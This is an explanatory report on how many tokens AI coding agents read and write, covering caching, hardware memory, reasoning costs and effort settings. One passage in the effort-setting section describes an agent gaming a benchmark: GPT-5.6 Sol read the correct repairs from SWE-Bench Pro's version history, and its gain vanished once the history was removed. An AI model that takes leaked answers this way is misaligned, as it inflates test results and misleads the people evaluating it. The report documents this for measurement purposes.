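In a chat, too, the model receives the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message. The formula for an agent therefore also applies to a chat, but with much smaller numbers. A chat may have six user messages where an agent takes 50 steps, and each exchange adds a question and an answer but usually no files or test reports.

A hypothetical chat starts with 2,000 tokens and grows by 700 with each exchange. Over six messages, the model reads a total of 22,500 tokens, and the context at the last message holds 5,500. The table compares the 50-step agent run with this chat and with a single 2,000-token question, by total tokens read and by distinct text.

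| Compared with | Tokens read | Agent run reads | Distinct tokens | Agent run has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 2,000 | 1,600 times as many | 2,000 | 54 times as many |
| A chat with six messages | 22,500 | 142 times as many | 5,500 | 20 times as many |

The same agent run uses 20 or 1,600 times as many tokens as a chat, depending on which chat you compare it with and how you count the tokens. Published multiples differ for the same reasons.

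The highest ratios come from Bai and colleagues, who found that a software repair took 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning problem and 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat about code. Their abstract rounds both to 1,000. The reasoning problems come from CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model works out what a short program does without any tools. The chats come from a 2023 collection based on ShareGPT, a site where people shared their exchanges with ChatGPT.

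Both baselines are very small. If the average repair took 1.5 million tokens, a multiple of 1,200 implies about 1,250 tokens for a whole conversation, and a multiple of 3,500 implies about 430 for a reasoning problem. Many people now paste more than 1,250 tokens into their first message of a chat. The counting method may also widen the gap. Bai and colleagues count an agent's whole history again at every step, but they may have counted each chat message only once, which is the most natural way to count a collection of finished conversations. If so, the agent totals include text that was reread at each step, while the chat totals leave out rereading.

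An agent also does more of the work than a chat does. It finds the relevant files, changes them and runs the tests. Someone who uses a chat for the same repair has to do all of this and copy the text back and forth, and will probably need more than one conversation. If a developer needed 20 conversations of 1,250 tokens each, the multiple would fall from 1,200 to 60. Bai and colleagues' figures are therefore a good measure of how much more a model processes when it repairs software by itself than when it answers a short question about code, but not of how many tokens an agent wastes.

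Anthropic's multiples are much lower. In a June 2025 article about its research feature, quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025), the company wrote that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats. It put the multiple at about 15 for multi-agent systems, which split a research question among several agents that search at the same time. The figures come from Anthropic's own data, but the company did not define a chat or say whether it counted re-read tokens.

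A multiple of 4 is possible even if Anthropic counted everything, including repeated text. An agent that takes ten steps with the starting context and growth used above reads 281,000 tokens. That is almost exactly 4 times the 70,500 tokens read in a six-message chat that starts with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions and uploaded documents instead of 2,000. Short agent runs and chats that start with a lot of text could therefore explain the figure. So could counting only distinct text, and Anthropic's statement doesn't show which explanation is right.

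The ratio between Anthropic's two figures is more reliable, provided that Anthropic counted both in the same way. A multi-agent system used a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic gave the figures as a reason to reserve multi-agent systems for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost, and they are useful for that kind of decision, at least for research tasks and mid-2025 models. They are a poor guide to how many tokens a coding agent will use. If a chat takes 20,000 tokens, multiplying by 4 gives an estimate of 80,000 for a task, which is less than a fifth of what GPT-5.4 used for an average benchmark repair and far below the mean for everyday coding.

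### Agents and people on one platform

Another kind of multiple compares the total tokens used by agents and by people. The main source is OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), agents first used more tokens than people on the platform on February 6, 2026. By the last week of September, they were using about seven times as many.

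The gap had widened quickly. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026), which relays OpenRouter data that the investment firm a16z published in August, reports that agents used nearly five times as many tokens as humans and that agents' use had grown about fourteenfold since February. Downing's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) gives the amounts as 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. These are probably daily figures, since 7.3 trillion a week would be only a small fraction of OpenRouter's traffic.

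Agents accounted for 76 percent of the 790 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in October, up from 8 percent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). OpenRouter's total was 37 percent higher than in September and nearly 25 times as high as in January.

OpenRouter cannot see directly whether a person or an agent sent a request, so each month it sorts its API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, into agentic, human and mixed. It does this based on how often a key's requests involve tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly one request follows another. If the sevenfold ratio still held in October, human keys produced about 11 percent of the tokens and mixed keys about 13 percent. Dividing up the mixed keys differently would therefore change the ratio considerably, though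 agents would remain well ahead.

The ratio of seven depends on how many agents and people use the platform as well as on how many tokens each of them uses, so it does not mean that an agent uses seven times as many tokens as a chat. If the number of agents doubled and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise to 14, although no task would use more tokens than before. The ratio is useful for working out how much of the platform's load comes from agents and how much from people.

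OpenRouter's breakdown of tokens by type is closer to a comparison of how agents and people work. Output, including reasoning, made up about 1 percent of agents' tokens in September and about 12 percent of people's. For every token the model wrote, it therefore read about 99 in agents' requests and about 7 in people's. The ratio for agents was roughly 13 times as high, regardless of the number of agents or people. This difference is much smaller than Bai and colleagues' multiples because it doesn't account for an agent also writing more over a whole task than a model does in a short chat.

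Cached tokens made up just under 90 percent of the tokens agents used in September, up from about 60 percent in January. Agents may not be re-reading more than before, because better caching raises the cached share even if they read the same text. OpenRouter reports that caching had improved across the industry.

These figures may not represent AI use in general. Earlier in 2026, SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* put OpenRouter's volume at about 28 trillion tokens a week, or roughly 1 percent of AI model use worldwide. SaaStr considers this a fair proxy for global trends because half of the traffic comes from outside the United States, but a geographically diverse group of users may still be atypical. OpenRouter doesn't handle questions typed into the ChatGPT app or Claude Code sessions that connect directly to Anthropic, so the worldwide ratio of agents' tokens to people's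 could be higher or lower than seven.

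## What does caching save, and what does it leave?

Caching makes most of an agent's input much cheaper, but it does not reduce the number of tokens the agent reads. In the TraceLab record, agents processed 55.1 billion tokens at a total cost of $40,431, of which re-read tokens made up about $24,000. At the full input price, the re-read tokens would have cost ten times as much, raising the total to about $255,000.

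### How the cache works

According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a model handles each request in two stages. It first processes all the input tokens in parallel, which is called prefill, and then generates the output tokens one at a time, which is called decode.

During prefill, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the model compares it with the keys of the tokens before it and combines their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when the harness adds text to the end of the context. The provider can store them and reuse them at the next step, which is why, in the first section's example, only 500 of the 16,500 input tokens at step 4 were fresh.

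For the same reason, a change near the beginning of the context alters the keys and values of everything after it. The chips can reuse the stored keys and values only up to the first token that differs. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions to test how well chips and software serve agents. The benchmark puts a unique marker at the start of each replay (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). Without the marker, a second replay of the same session could reuse the first one's cache, and the hardware would look better than it is.

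Identical text can also produce different tokens. A tokenizer may merge characters across the point where old text meets new, so tokenizing only the new text can give different tokens than tokenizing the whole text. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running models, solves this by restarting one token before the first change. On one AgentX trace, this method produced the same tokens as tokenizing the whole text at all 1,087 transitions between steps, and cut the average time from 185 to 11 milliseconds.

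The stored keys and values must also still exist when the next request arrives. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, and a busy server may have to delete its own sooner to make room.

Anyone who serves an open-weight model on several chips also has to send each request to the chip that holds its cache. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of MiniMax M3 in which each of four chips held a quarter of the cache that the others couldn't use. With 32 sessions running at once, only 28.8 percent of the input came from the cache, although 96 percent could have. When a 300,000-token session reached the wrong chip, that chip had to process the whole session again.

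Software faults can reduce the savings from caching just as much. In a test with DeepSeek V4, AMD's serving software, ATOM, at first reused only 5.6 percent of the input. It found most of the matches but discarded them because it had deleted a small piece of each stored context that the model needed to resume. A fix raised the hit rate to 96.45 percent.

### Hits, misses and waiting

The commercial services behind Claude Code and Codex reach similar rates in everyday use. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of input tokens that came from the cache:

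| What the step follows | Claude Code | Codex | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool result | 97.9% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| A user's message | 86.9% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| All steps | 95.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% |

Most tools finish within seconds, but a person needs time to read, think and type. In the TraceLab record, half of the pauses spent waiting for a person lasted no more than 1.4 minutes, but one in ten lasted more than 20. Some steps began to miss the cache when the pause exceeded five minutes, and nearly all missed it after an hour. A slow tool can also cause a cache miss, but this rarely happens in Codex because it moves long jobs into the background.

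If the cache had never lost anything, the overall hit rate would have been about 99 percent. The difference between 95.7 and 99 percent looks small, but it accounts for most of the fresh tokens. Dividing Zhu and colleagues' totals by the number of steps shows where they came from:

| What the step follows | Steps | Fresh tokens per step | New text per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool result | 313,890 | 3,600 | 1,270 |
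| A user's message | 33,960 | 33,200 | 940 |

A typical user message adds little text, but if the cache has expired, the model must reprocess the whole session to answer it. Steps after a user's message accounted for a tenth of all steps but half of the fresh tokens.

Overall, there were 5.3 fresh tokens for every token of new text from users and tools (8.1 for Claude Code and 3.9 for Codex). About 1.84 billion of the fresh tokens were not new text from users or tools. Part of this excess is output that some services process a second time as input, but the whole record contains only 187 million output tokens, so output can explain at most about a tenth of it. Most of the rest was older context that the cache could no longer supply.

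An expired cache can make a short question expensive. Re-reading 150,000 tokens of context from the cache costs 7.5 cents at the list price for Claude Opus 4.7. If the cache has expired, processing and storing them again costs 94 cents. Zhu and colleagues calculated that if no cache had expired while the agent waited for a person, fresh tokens would have fallen by 46 percent and the total bill by 12.8 percent, or $5,189. They call this an upper bound because it assumes the cache would have survived every pause, including those that lasted days.

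Providers could prevent many of these misses by keeping caches longer, but the caches of idle sessions would then take up more memory. Zhu and colleagues estimated this trade-off from the pauses in their record. They assumed that a step reuses all of its earlier context if it starts within the time limit and none if it starts later.

| Cache kept for | Hit rate | Fresh tokens per token of new text | Memory for waiting sessions, relative to active ones |
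|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 18.9 | 0.74 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 7.4 | about 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 1.8 | 5.07 |

Keeping the cache for an hour instead of five minutes raises the hit rate by less than five percentage points, but it cuts fresh tokens by about three quarters. It also takes 2.7 times as much memory for waiting sessions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of memory relative to the price of recomputing the context.

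### What the tokens cost after the discount

Even with a discount of 90 percent, re-read tokens made up most of the TraceLab bill:

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost | Average price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read | 95.4% | 59.5% | $0.46 |
| Fresh | 4.2% | 29.2% | $5 |
| Output | 0.3% | 11.2% | $24 |

At list prices, an output token costs 50 times as much as a re-read token for the Claude models in Zhu and colleagues' price list, and 60 times as much for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But the agents re-read about 280 tokens for every token they wrote. An average step writes 520 tokens, so at a ratio of 50, re-reading the context costs more than writing once the context exceeds 26,000 tokens. The context was longer than that at most steps in the record.

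The median cost per session was 24 cents for fresh tokens, 17 cents for re-read tokens and 16 cents for output. Re-reading still dominates the overall bill because a few long sessions account for so much of it. Someone who mostly gives an agent small, separate tasks may spend more on writing the context to the cache than on reading it back.

Bai and colleagues found that re-reading was also the largest cost in benchmark repairs, even though each repair starts in a new session. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's repairs, re-read tokens were the largest category in all five phases, by both number and cost. Output was relatively high only during setup, when the agent did most of its planning.

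The 31-step repair that Bai and colleagues traced in detail shows how these costs build up. Re-reading the context added a fairly stable cost to each step, which rose slowly over the repair. The expensive steps were those where the agent added something new to the context. Of the six steps they single out, fresh input was the largest cost in three, where the agent opened files or ran tests. Output was the largest in the other three, where it planned the repair, wrote a test script and summarized its work. Looking only at the most expensive steps would therefore hide the fact that most of the money went on re-reading.

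Bai and colleagues write that an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a re-read token. This is correct for GPT-5, at $10 and $0.125 per million, but their analysis is of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's list prices of $15 and $0.30 give a ratio of 50. The correction strengthens their conclusion, since re-read tokens then weigh more heavily against output. (Their printed cost formula for GPT-5 has a different problem. It charges re-read tokens a fifth of the input price, although the prices they quote make it a tenth. If they used the formula as printed, they overestimated GPT-5's re-reading costs by a factor of two.)

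These shares also change when providers change their discounts, even if the agents behave the same way. The larger discount on Claude Opus 5.5 makes an output token 100 times as expensive as a re-read one. If that discount applied to the whole TraceLab record and all other prices stayed the same, re-read and fresh tokens would each make up about 42 percent of the cost, and output tokens about 16 percent.

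### What the hardware still has to do

Even with caching, the hardware operator has to keep the context in memory and read it again for every new token. Epoch AI estimates that for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the stored keys and values take up about 35 kilobytes per token of context, or 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. The chips also have to read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters, but one read serves all the requests they process together, whereas each session's cached context has to be read separately.

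SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* reports that the median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis collected more than 8,000 sessions by recording its employees' Claude Code and Codex traffic, and published 393 of the Claude Code sessions without their text. The published data include the length and timing of each request and show which parts of the context repeat. Only sessions with at least 20 requests were eligible, so these figures describe fairly long sessions. The same rule would exclude about half of the sessions in the TraceLab record.

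When Quilici and colleagues replayed the data on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request was smaller, with 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. One in ten requests had more than 272,000 input tokens. Part of the difference may arise because each benchmark run lasts an hour, so faster hardware gets through more of the recorded requests.

For a model with the same cache size per token as Kimi K2.6, the keys and values of an 88,000-token context would take up 3.1 gigabytes. Reading them once for each of 413 output tokens would move about 1.3 terabytes. Providers can reduce the amount of data moved with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple decoding speed.

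Quilici and colleagues also measured how much cached context fits in the fast memory on the chips themselves. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight Nvidia GPUs at a time, with a further three terabytes of ordinary server memory for overflow:

| GPU | Sessions at once | Cached tokens in GPU memory | Input from GPU memory | Input from server memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 384 | 43 million | 91% | 1.36% |
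| B200 | 196 | 22 million | 73% | nearly 20% |

In both tests, GPU memory had room for about 112,000 cached tokens per session, but the B200 system relied much more on server memory. A larger shared pool may work better when several sessions need a lot of space at once, although the two tests alone cannot confirm this.

Loading context from server memory is slower than finding it on the GPU but much faster than computing it again. In a test of ATOM, reloading 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds and recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds. Memory can still run out. Quilici and colleagues describe a server with 32 simultaneous sessions on which each request reserved space for its whole context before it started. After 28 requests, all the remaining ones were stuck waiting for memory. When the developers changed the software to reserve space in smaller pieces, it completed 120 requests.

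Memory use per token depends heavily on the model and the software. One change to LMCache, a program that stores cached context outside the GPU, cut the storage for each DeepSeek V4 token almost twentyfold by keeping only the parts the model would need again. Such savings matter beyond individual servers because, as Downing reports, agents' cached prompts are adding to demand for memory that is already in short supply.

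Epoch AI estimated how context length affects the combined output of the about 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6 and that each request produces 1,000 output tokens. The last column adds the input tokens.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
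| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

When each request contains 16 times as much input, the chips produce a fortieth as much output, but the total number of tokens they process, including input, falls by less than a factor of three.

These figures assume no caching between steps. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the chips process all 128,000 input tokens for each request. An agent with a working cache would skip nearly all of that computation, so 500 million output tokens per second is probably too low for agents.

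Epoch AI's formulas give a rough idea of how much the missing cache matters. Before adjustments for real-world efficiency, processing an 8,000-token input takes about 1 millisecond of a 72-chip system's computing time, and moving the cached data needed to write 1,000 output tokens takes about 0.5 milliseconds. At 128,000 tokens, moving the data would take about 8 milliseconds, and processing the input would take more than 16 because computation grows faster than context length. Caching avoids most of the input processing, so the chips could plausibly produce several times as much output for agents as the table suggests. At 128,000 tokens, they would still have to move about 16 times as much cached data per output token as at 8,000.

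Serving agents depends heavily on memory, so the capacity to run them can grow at a different rate from computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a later analysis for Epoch AI, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

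## How much do reasoning tokens add?

Reasoning tokens are a tiny part of what a coding agent processes. In the Codex sessions of the TraceLab record, they made up 41 percent of output tokens but only 0.14 percent of all tokens. Their share of cost and time is larger, because output tokens are the most expensive and take the longest to produce. The amount of reasoning also affects how many steps an agent takes, and the agent rereads the whole context at every step.

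### How models reason and what providers charge for it

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons what fails. An agent can also reason between tool calls, so a task with nine steps may include nine stretches of reasoning.

Users see little of the reasoning text. Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, depending on the settings, and OpenAI offers only summaries. Both charge for the full reasoning at the output price. A sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows a request with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning and 162 are the visible answer. OpenAI says responses usually use between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If a developer sets the output limit too low, the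 model can reach it before writing any answer, and the developer still pays for the reasoning.

Developers cannot turn reasoning off in some of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, but they can ask for less of it by lowering the effort setting.

### When reasoning stays in the context

OpenAI recommends that developers send the model's reasoning back to it with each tool result so it can continue where it left off. Once the user sends a new message, the older reasoning drops out of the context. Anthropic had the same rule in 2025, according to its *Understanding the context window*. Some newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning even after a new user message, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

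Reasoning tokens that drop out of the context immediately count once, but 1,000 that stay for 50 further steps add another 50,000 input tokens. The cost rises much less than the token count. At the list prices for Claude Opus 4.7, writing the 1,000 tokens costs 2.5 cents, reading them as fresh input at the next step costs 0.6 cents, and reading them from the cache at the other 49 steps costs 2.5 cents in total. Keeping the reasoning therefore slightly more than doubles its cost. With the larger cache discount on Opus 5.5, the 49 cached readings would cost about half as much as writing the tokens.

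OpenAI's rule may explain why Codex contexts often shrank when a user sent a message. Codex wrote about 2,000 reasoning tokens per user message on average, so discarding them would shorten the context whenever the new message was shorter than the old reasoning. Contexts in Claude Code rarely shrank at that point, as expected if its models kept their reasoning.

### The share in real coding work

TraceLab's reasoning figures cover only Codex, because Claude Code's logs do not separate reasoning from other output. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues counted 26.43 billion input tokens and 90.1 million output tokens, 36.8 million of them reasoning tokens. An average Codex step had 415 output tokens, including 170 reasoning tokens.

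| Measure | Share due to writing reasoning |
|---|---|
| All tokens processed | 0.14% |
| Cost at list prices | about 3–6% |
| Time spent generating | about 23% |
| Output tokens | 41% |

The cost share is a range because the sessions used several models. The reasoning tokens would have cost about $550 at GPT-5.4's output price and $1,100 at GPT-5.5's, out of a Codex total of about $17,800.

The time share assumes that Codex models write reasoning as fast as other text. Zhu and colleagues measured 61 tokens per second once output had started. At that speed, 170 reasoning tokens take 2.8 seconds of a generation that lasts about 12 seconds, including the wait for the first token.

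These shares count each reasoning token only when the model writes it, and rereading adds more. At steps where the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,838 tokens, of which reasoning could have supplied only about 170. Old reasoning would therefore make up at most about 9 percent of Codex's input even if Codex kept all of it, and the real share must be lower because Codex discards some.

Similar figures for Claude may become available, because Anthropic's interface for developers can now report reasoning tokens separately, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

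### Single questions and the price reversal

When a model answers a single question without tools, it has little to read, so reasoning makes up most of the cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, measured this with eight models on nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming problems. The table lists the five models with the highest total cost. The list price, which Chen and colleagues used to rank the models, is the price of a million input tokens plus that of a million output tokens.

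| Model | List price | Reasoning tokens | Actual cost | Share due to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24.2 million | $768 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34.1 million | $527 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | 91.9 million | $1,169 | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | 91.6 million | $290 | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 208.7 million | $643 | 97% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest list price of the five, but it cost 22 percent more to run than GPT-5.2 because it wrote six times as many reasoning tokens. On one competition problem about a lottery, both models found the right answer and wrote explanations of similar length. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash 11,749, which made its answer two and a half times as expensive. (The text of the paper gives GPT-5.2's reasoning as 562 tokens, but that is the length of its written answer.)

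Chen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight models on nine sets of tasks, for a total of 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8 percent, the model with the lower list price cost more. To check whether reasoning was the cause, they recalculated every bill without charging for reasoning tokens. The average number of these reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

In the paper's most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, despite a lower list price. This comparison is less convincing because the paper's wording suggests that Haiku ran without extended reasoning. The largest cost gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which both reasoned, was 6.2-fold.

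A later version of the study finds a reversal in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons (Moon, 2026, *The Price of Thinking*). It includes agents, where the number of turns and the growth of the context also contribute to reversals. For agents, the sum of input and output prices is also a poor guide because it leaves out the price of re-read tokens, the largest part of a coding agent's bill.

Newer models can need far less reasoning for the same result. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach roughly 27 percent accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same accuracy, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's output tokens were more expensive. Since the model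 and the effort setting both changed, the comparison doesn't show how lowering the effort setting would affect either model.

### What the effort setting changes

Effort settings usually run from "none" or "low" to "xhigh" or "max", but they do not correspond to fixed numbers of tokens. To implement them, some developers train a model to respond to an effort word in its instructions, some penalize long answers during training, and some cut the reasoning off at a set length.

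GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort and Claude Sonnet 5 to high. Moon gave Sonnet 5 the same 30 competition problems five times with effort set to high and five times with no setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, the two should be equivalent, but answers cost 8.0 cents each with the high setting and 7.0 cents with the default. Accuracy was 92.7 percent with the high setting and 91.3 percent with the default, too small a difference to show that either was more accurate.

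Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed measurements on agents in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. They varied the effort setting of eight models and kept the tasks, instructions and harness the same. The table shows the percentage of 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 that each of six of these models solved. Sol, Terra and Luna are versions of GPT-5.6, from most to least expensive. The highest setting is "xhigh" for these three and "max" for the others.

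| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

More effort helped the GPT-5.6 models, especially Luna, but Inkling did best with no reasoning. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so differences of a few points could be chance. When Sol went from high to xhigh effort, for example, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. Sun and colleagues note that higher effort also reduced accuracy in most runs in the 2025 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

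Reasoning helped much more on single mathematics problems than on Terminal-Bench. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised Terra's score from 7.3 to 89.7 percent on the mathematics problems and from 60.7 to 65.2 percent on Terminal-Bench. An agent can run a command and look at the result, which may replace some of the reasoning it would otherwise need.

To see what effort costs when it isn't needed, Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting. These are Sol's averages on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems:

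| | Low | Xhigh | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 14.7 | 28.4 | 1.9 |
| Input cost | $0.17 | $0.60 | 3.5 |
| Output cost, including reasoning | $0.10 | $0.64 | 6.4 |
| Total cost | $0.27 | $1.24 | 4.5 |

Sol wrote more at each step and took almost twice as many steps. If input tokens grew with the square of the number of steps, they would have risen 3.7-fold, close to the 3.5-fold increase in input cost. Sun and colleagues give these averages in dollars, but input tokens probably rose at least as much, because long runs tend to get a larger share of their input from the cache, where tokens cost less.

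The direct cost of reasoning was fairly small even at high effort. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, reasoning accounted for at most 15 percent of the cost of tasks solved at every setting, when the logs recorded it. Input accounted for 69 to 91 percent.

### Does more reasoning save steps?

More reasoning could offset its own cost if it led to fewer steps. An average Codex step re-reads about 117,000 tokens, and an output token costs 60 times as much as a re-read one. Avoiding one step therefore saves enough to pay for about 1,900 reasoning tokens, eleven times as many as Codex writes in an average step. Even if Codex wrote all 1,900 to avoid one step, it would use about 115,000 fewer tokens overall.

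Sun and colleagues found such a saving when they compared low reasoning effort with none. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls with reasoning turned off and 5.4 at low effort. The model wrote more before each action at low effort, but turning reasoning off raised the input cost about twelvefold and the total cost 4.6-fold.

Above low effort, the number of steps rose again, at least for Sol, partly because agents check their work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, its average number of planned, run or confirmed checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3. It also checked more on tasks it failed at both settings, so the extra checks did not always help.

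Agents also spent steps looking for existing answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's version history, which could include the correct repair. Sol read that repair in 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro | Solved at low | Solved at xhigh |
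|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Corrected environment | 59.1% | 59.1% |

In the corrected environment, Sol no longer gained anything from higher effort, but Kimi K3 still improved from 54.5 to 70.5 percent, and Sonnet 5 fell from 56.8 to 50 percent. With only 44 problems, each one counts for more than two percentage points. Costs rose with effort for all eight models. On the tasks they always solved, the highest setting cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much as the lowest setting that used reasoning.

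A low setting is only cheap if the model can do the task. On DeepSWE, where each model ran four times per setting, Sun and colleagues calculated the success rate and cost of making one attempt and then a second if the first failed. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the cost of each solved task:

| Model | Solved at low | Cost per solved task | Solved at xhigh | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
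| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | $1.04 | 70.6% | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | $1.75 | 72.0% | $3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | $2.83 | 79.9% | $7.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | $8.69 | 64.2% | $27.43 |

Luna solved almost no tasks at low effort, so xhigh was cheaper per solved task, even though each attempt cost far more. The other three models solved more tasks at xhigh, but their cost per solved task roughly doubled or tripled. Sol got most of the benefit by starting at low effort and switching to xhigh only after a failure. It solved 76.8 percent of tasks this way, at an average of $3.80 per task attempted, compared with 79.9 percent at $6.04 when both attempts used xhigh.

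## How many tokens does an agent use per hour?

A coding agent reads an average of about 20 million tokens and writes about 67,000 per active hour, according to the TraceLab record of 43 developers. Active hours include time the agent spends generating text or running tools, but not time spent waiting for a person. An agent with fast tools or a very long context can use several times as many tokens per hour, and one that mostly runs slow experiments can use far fewer.

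### From seconds per step to tokens per hour

An agent takes its steps one after another, so the time per step determines how many fit into an hour:

steps per hour = 3,600 / (seconds generating + seconds running tools)

input tokens per hour = steps per hour × average context

For output tokens, the average output per step takes the place of the context.

Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 11.5 seconds of generation and 16.8 seconds of tool time per step, which gives 127 steps per hour. Their total response time for all tasks, 2,783 hours, gives 128, because generation and tool use sometimes overlap. Dividing the tokens in the record by those 2,783 hours gives the hourly rates:

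| Per active hour | Amount |
|---|---|
| Steps | 128 |
| Input tokens | 19.7 million |
| Re-read part of the input | 18.9 million |
| Fresh part of the input | 0.84 million |
| Output tokens | 67,000 |

Zhu and colleagues did not publish these rates. The rates are calculated from their published times and totals, so any error in the timings affects them. The 11.5-second average is probably a little low because it appears to count steps with no usable generation time as zero. About one step in eight has no usable time, and nearly all of those are in Codex. Steps with a measured time averaged 13.2 seconds. If the others took as long, the agent would take 120 steps and read 18.4 million tokens per hour.

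The tool time, however, is too high for an agent working alone, because it includes some waiting for people. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and the wait for an answer counts as tool time. In Codex, tools were running for only about four fifths of the time between a tool request and its result. The rest was spent starting commands, passing results back and, Zhu and colleagues suspect, waiting for approval to run commands.

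Subagents could also inflate the hourly rate, because several can run at once and their tokens all count toward the same hour. The developers' agents started subagents only about 1,400 times in 432,510 tool calls, but one such call can cover many steps.

The average combines two quite different patterns. Codex wrote about 34 tokens per second and Claude Code about 47, including the wait for the first token. (Zhu and colleagues' text calls these speeds medians, but their chart labels them as weighted averages.) Dividing each agent's average output by its speed gives the generation time per step. The tool time for Codex comes from the calls with reliable timings, and the remainder of the total belongs to Claude Code. This gives a rough split:

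| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds generating per step | 12 | 15 |
| Seconds running tools per step | 8 | 30 |
| Steps per hour | about 180 | about 80 |
| Average context | 122,000 | 203,000 |
| Input tokens per hour | about 22 million | about 16 million |

Claude Code read more at each step but took fewer than half as many steps per hour. Tool calls that lasted more than a minute made up only 4.9 percent of its calls but 92 percent of its tool time.

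### What counts as an hour

The rate depends heavily on which parts of the day are included. The table divides the same number of tokens by four measures of time. In the third row, any pause longer than an hour counts as one hour.

| Time counted | Hours in the record | Steps per hour | Input per hour | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 1,141 | 313 | 48 million | 164,000 |
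| Generation and tools | 2,783 | 128 | 19.7 million | 67,000 |
| Open sessions, with pauses capped | about 7,700 | 47 | 7.2 million | 24,000 |
| Open sessions, with all pauses | about 35,000 | 10 | 1.6 million | 5,300 |

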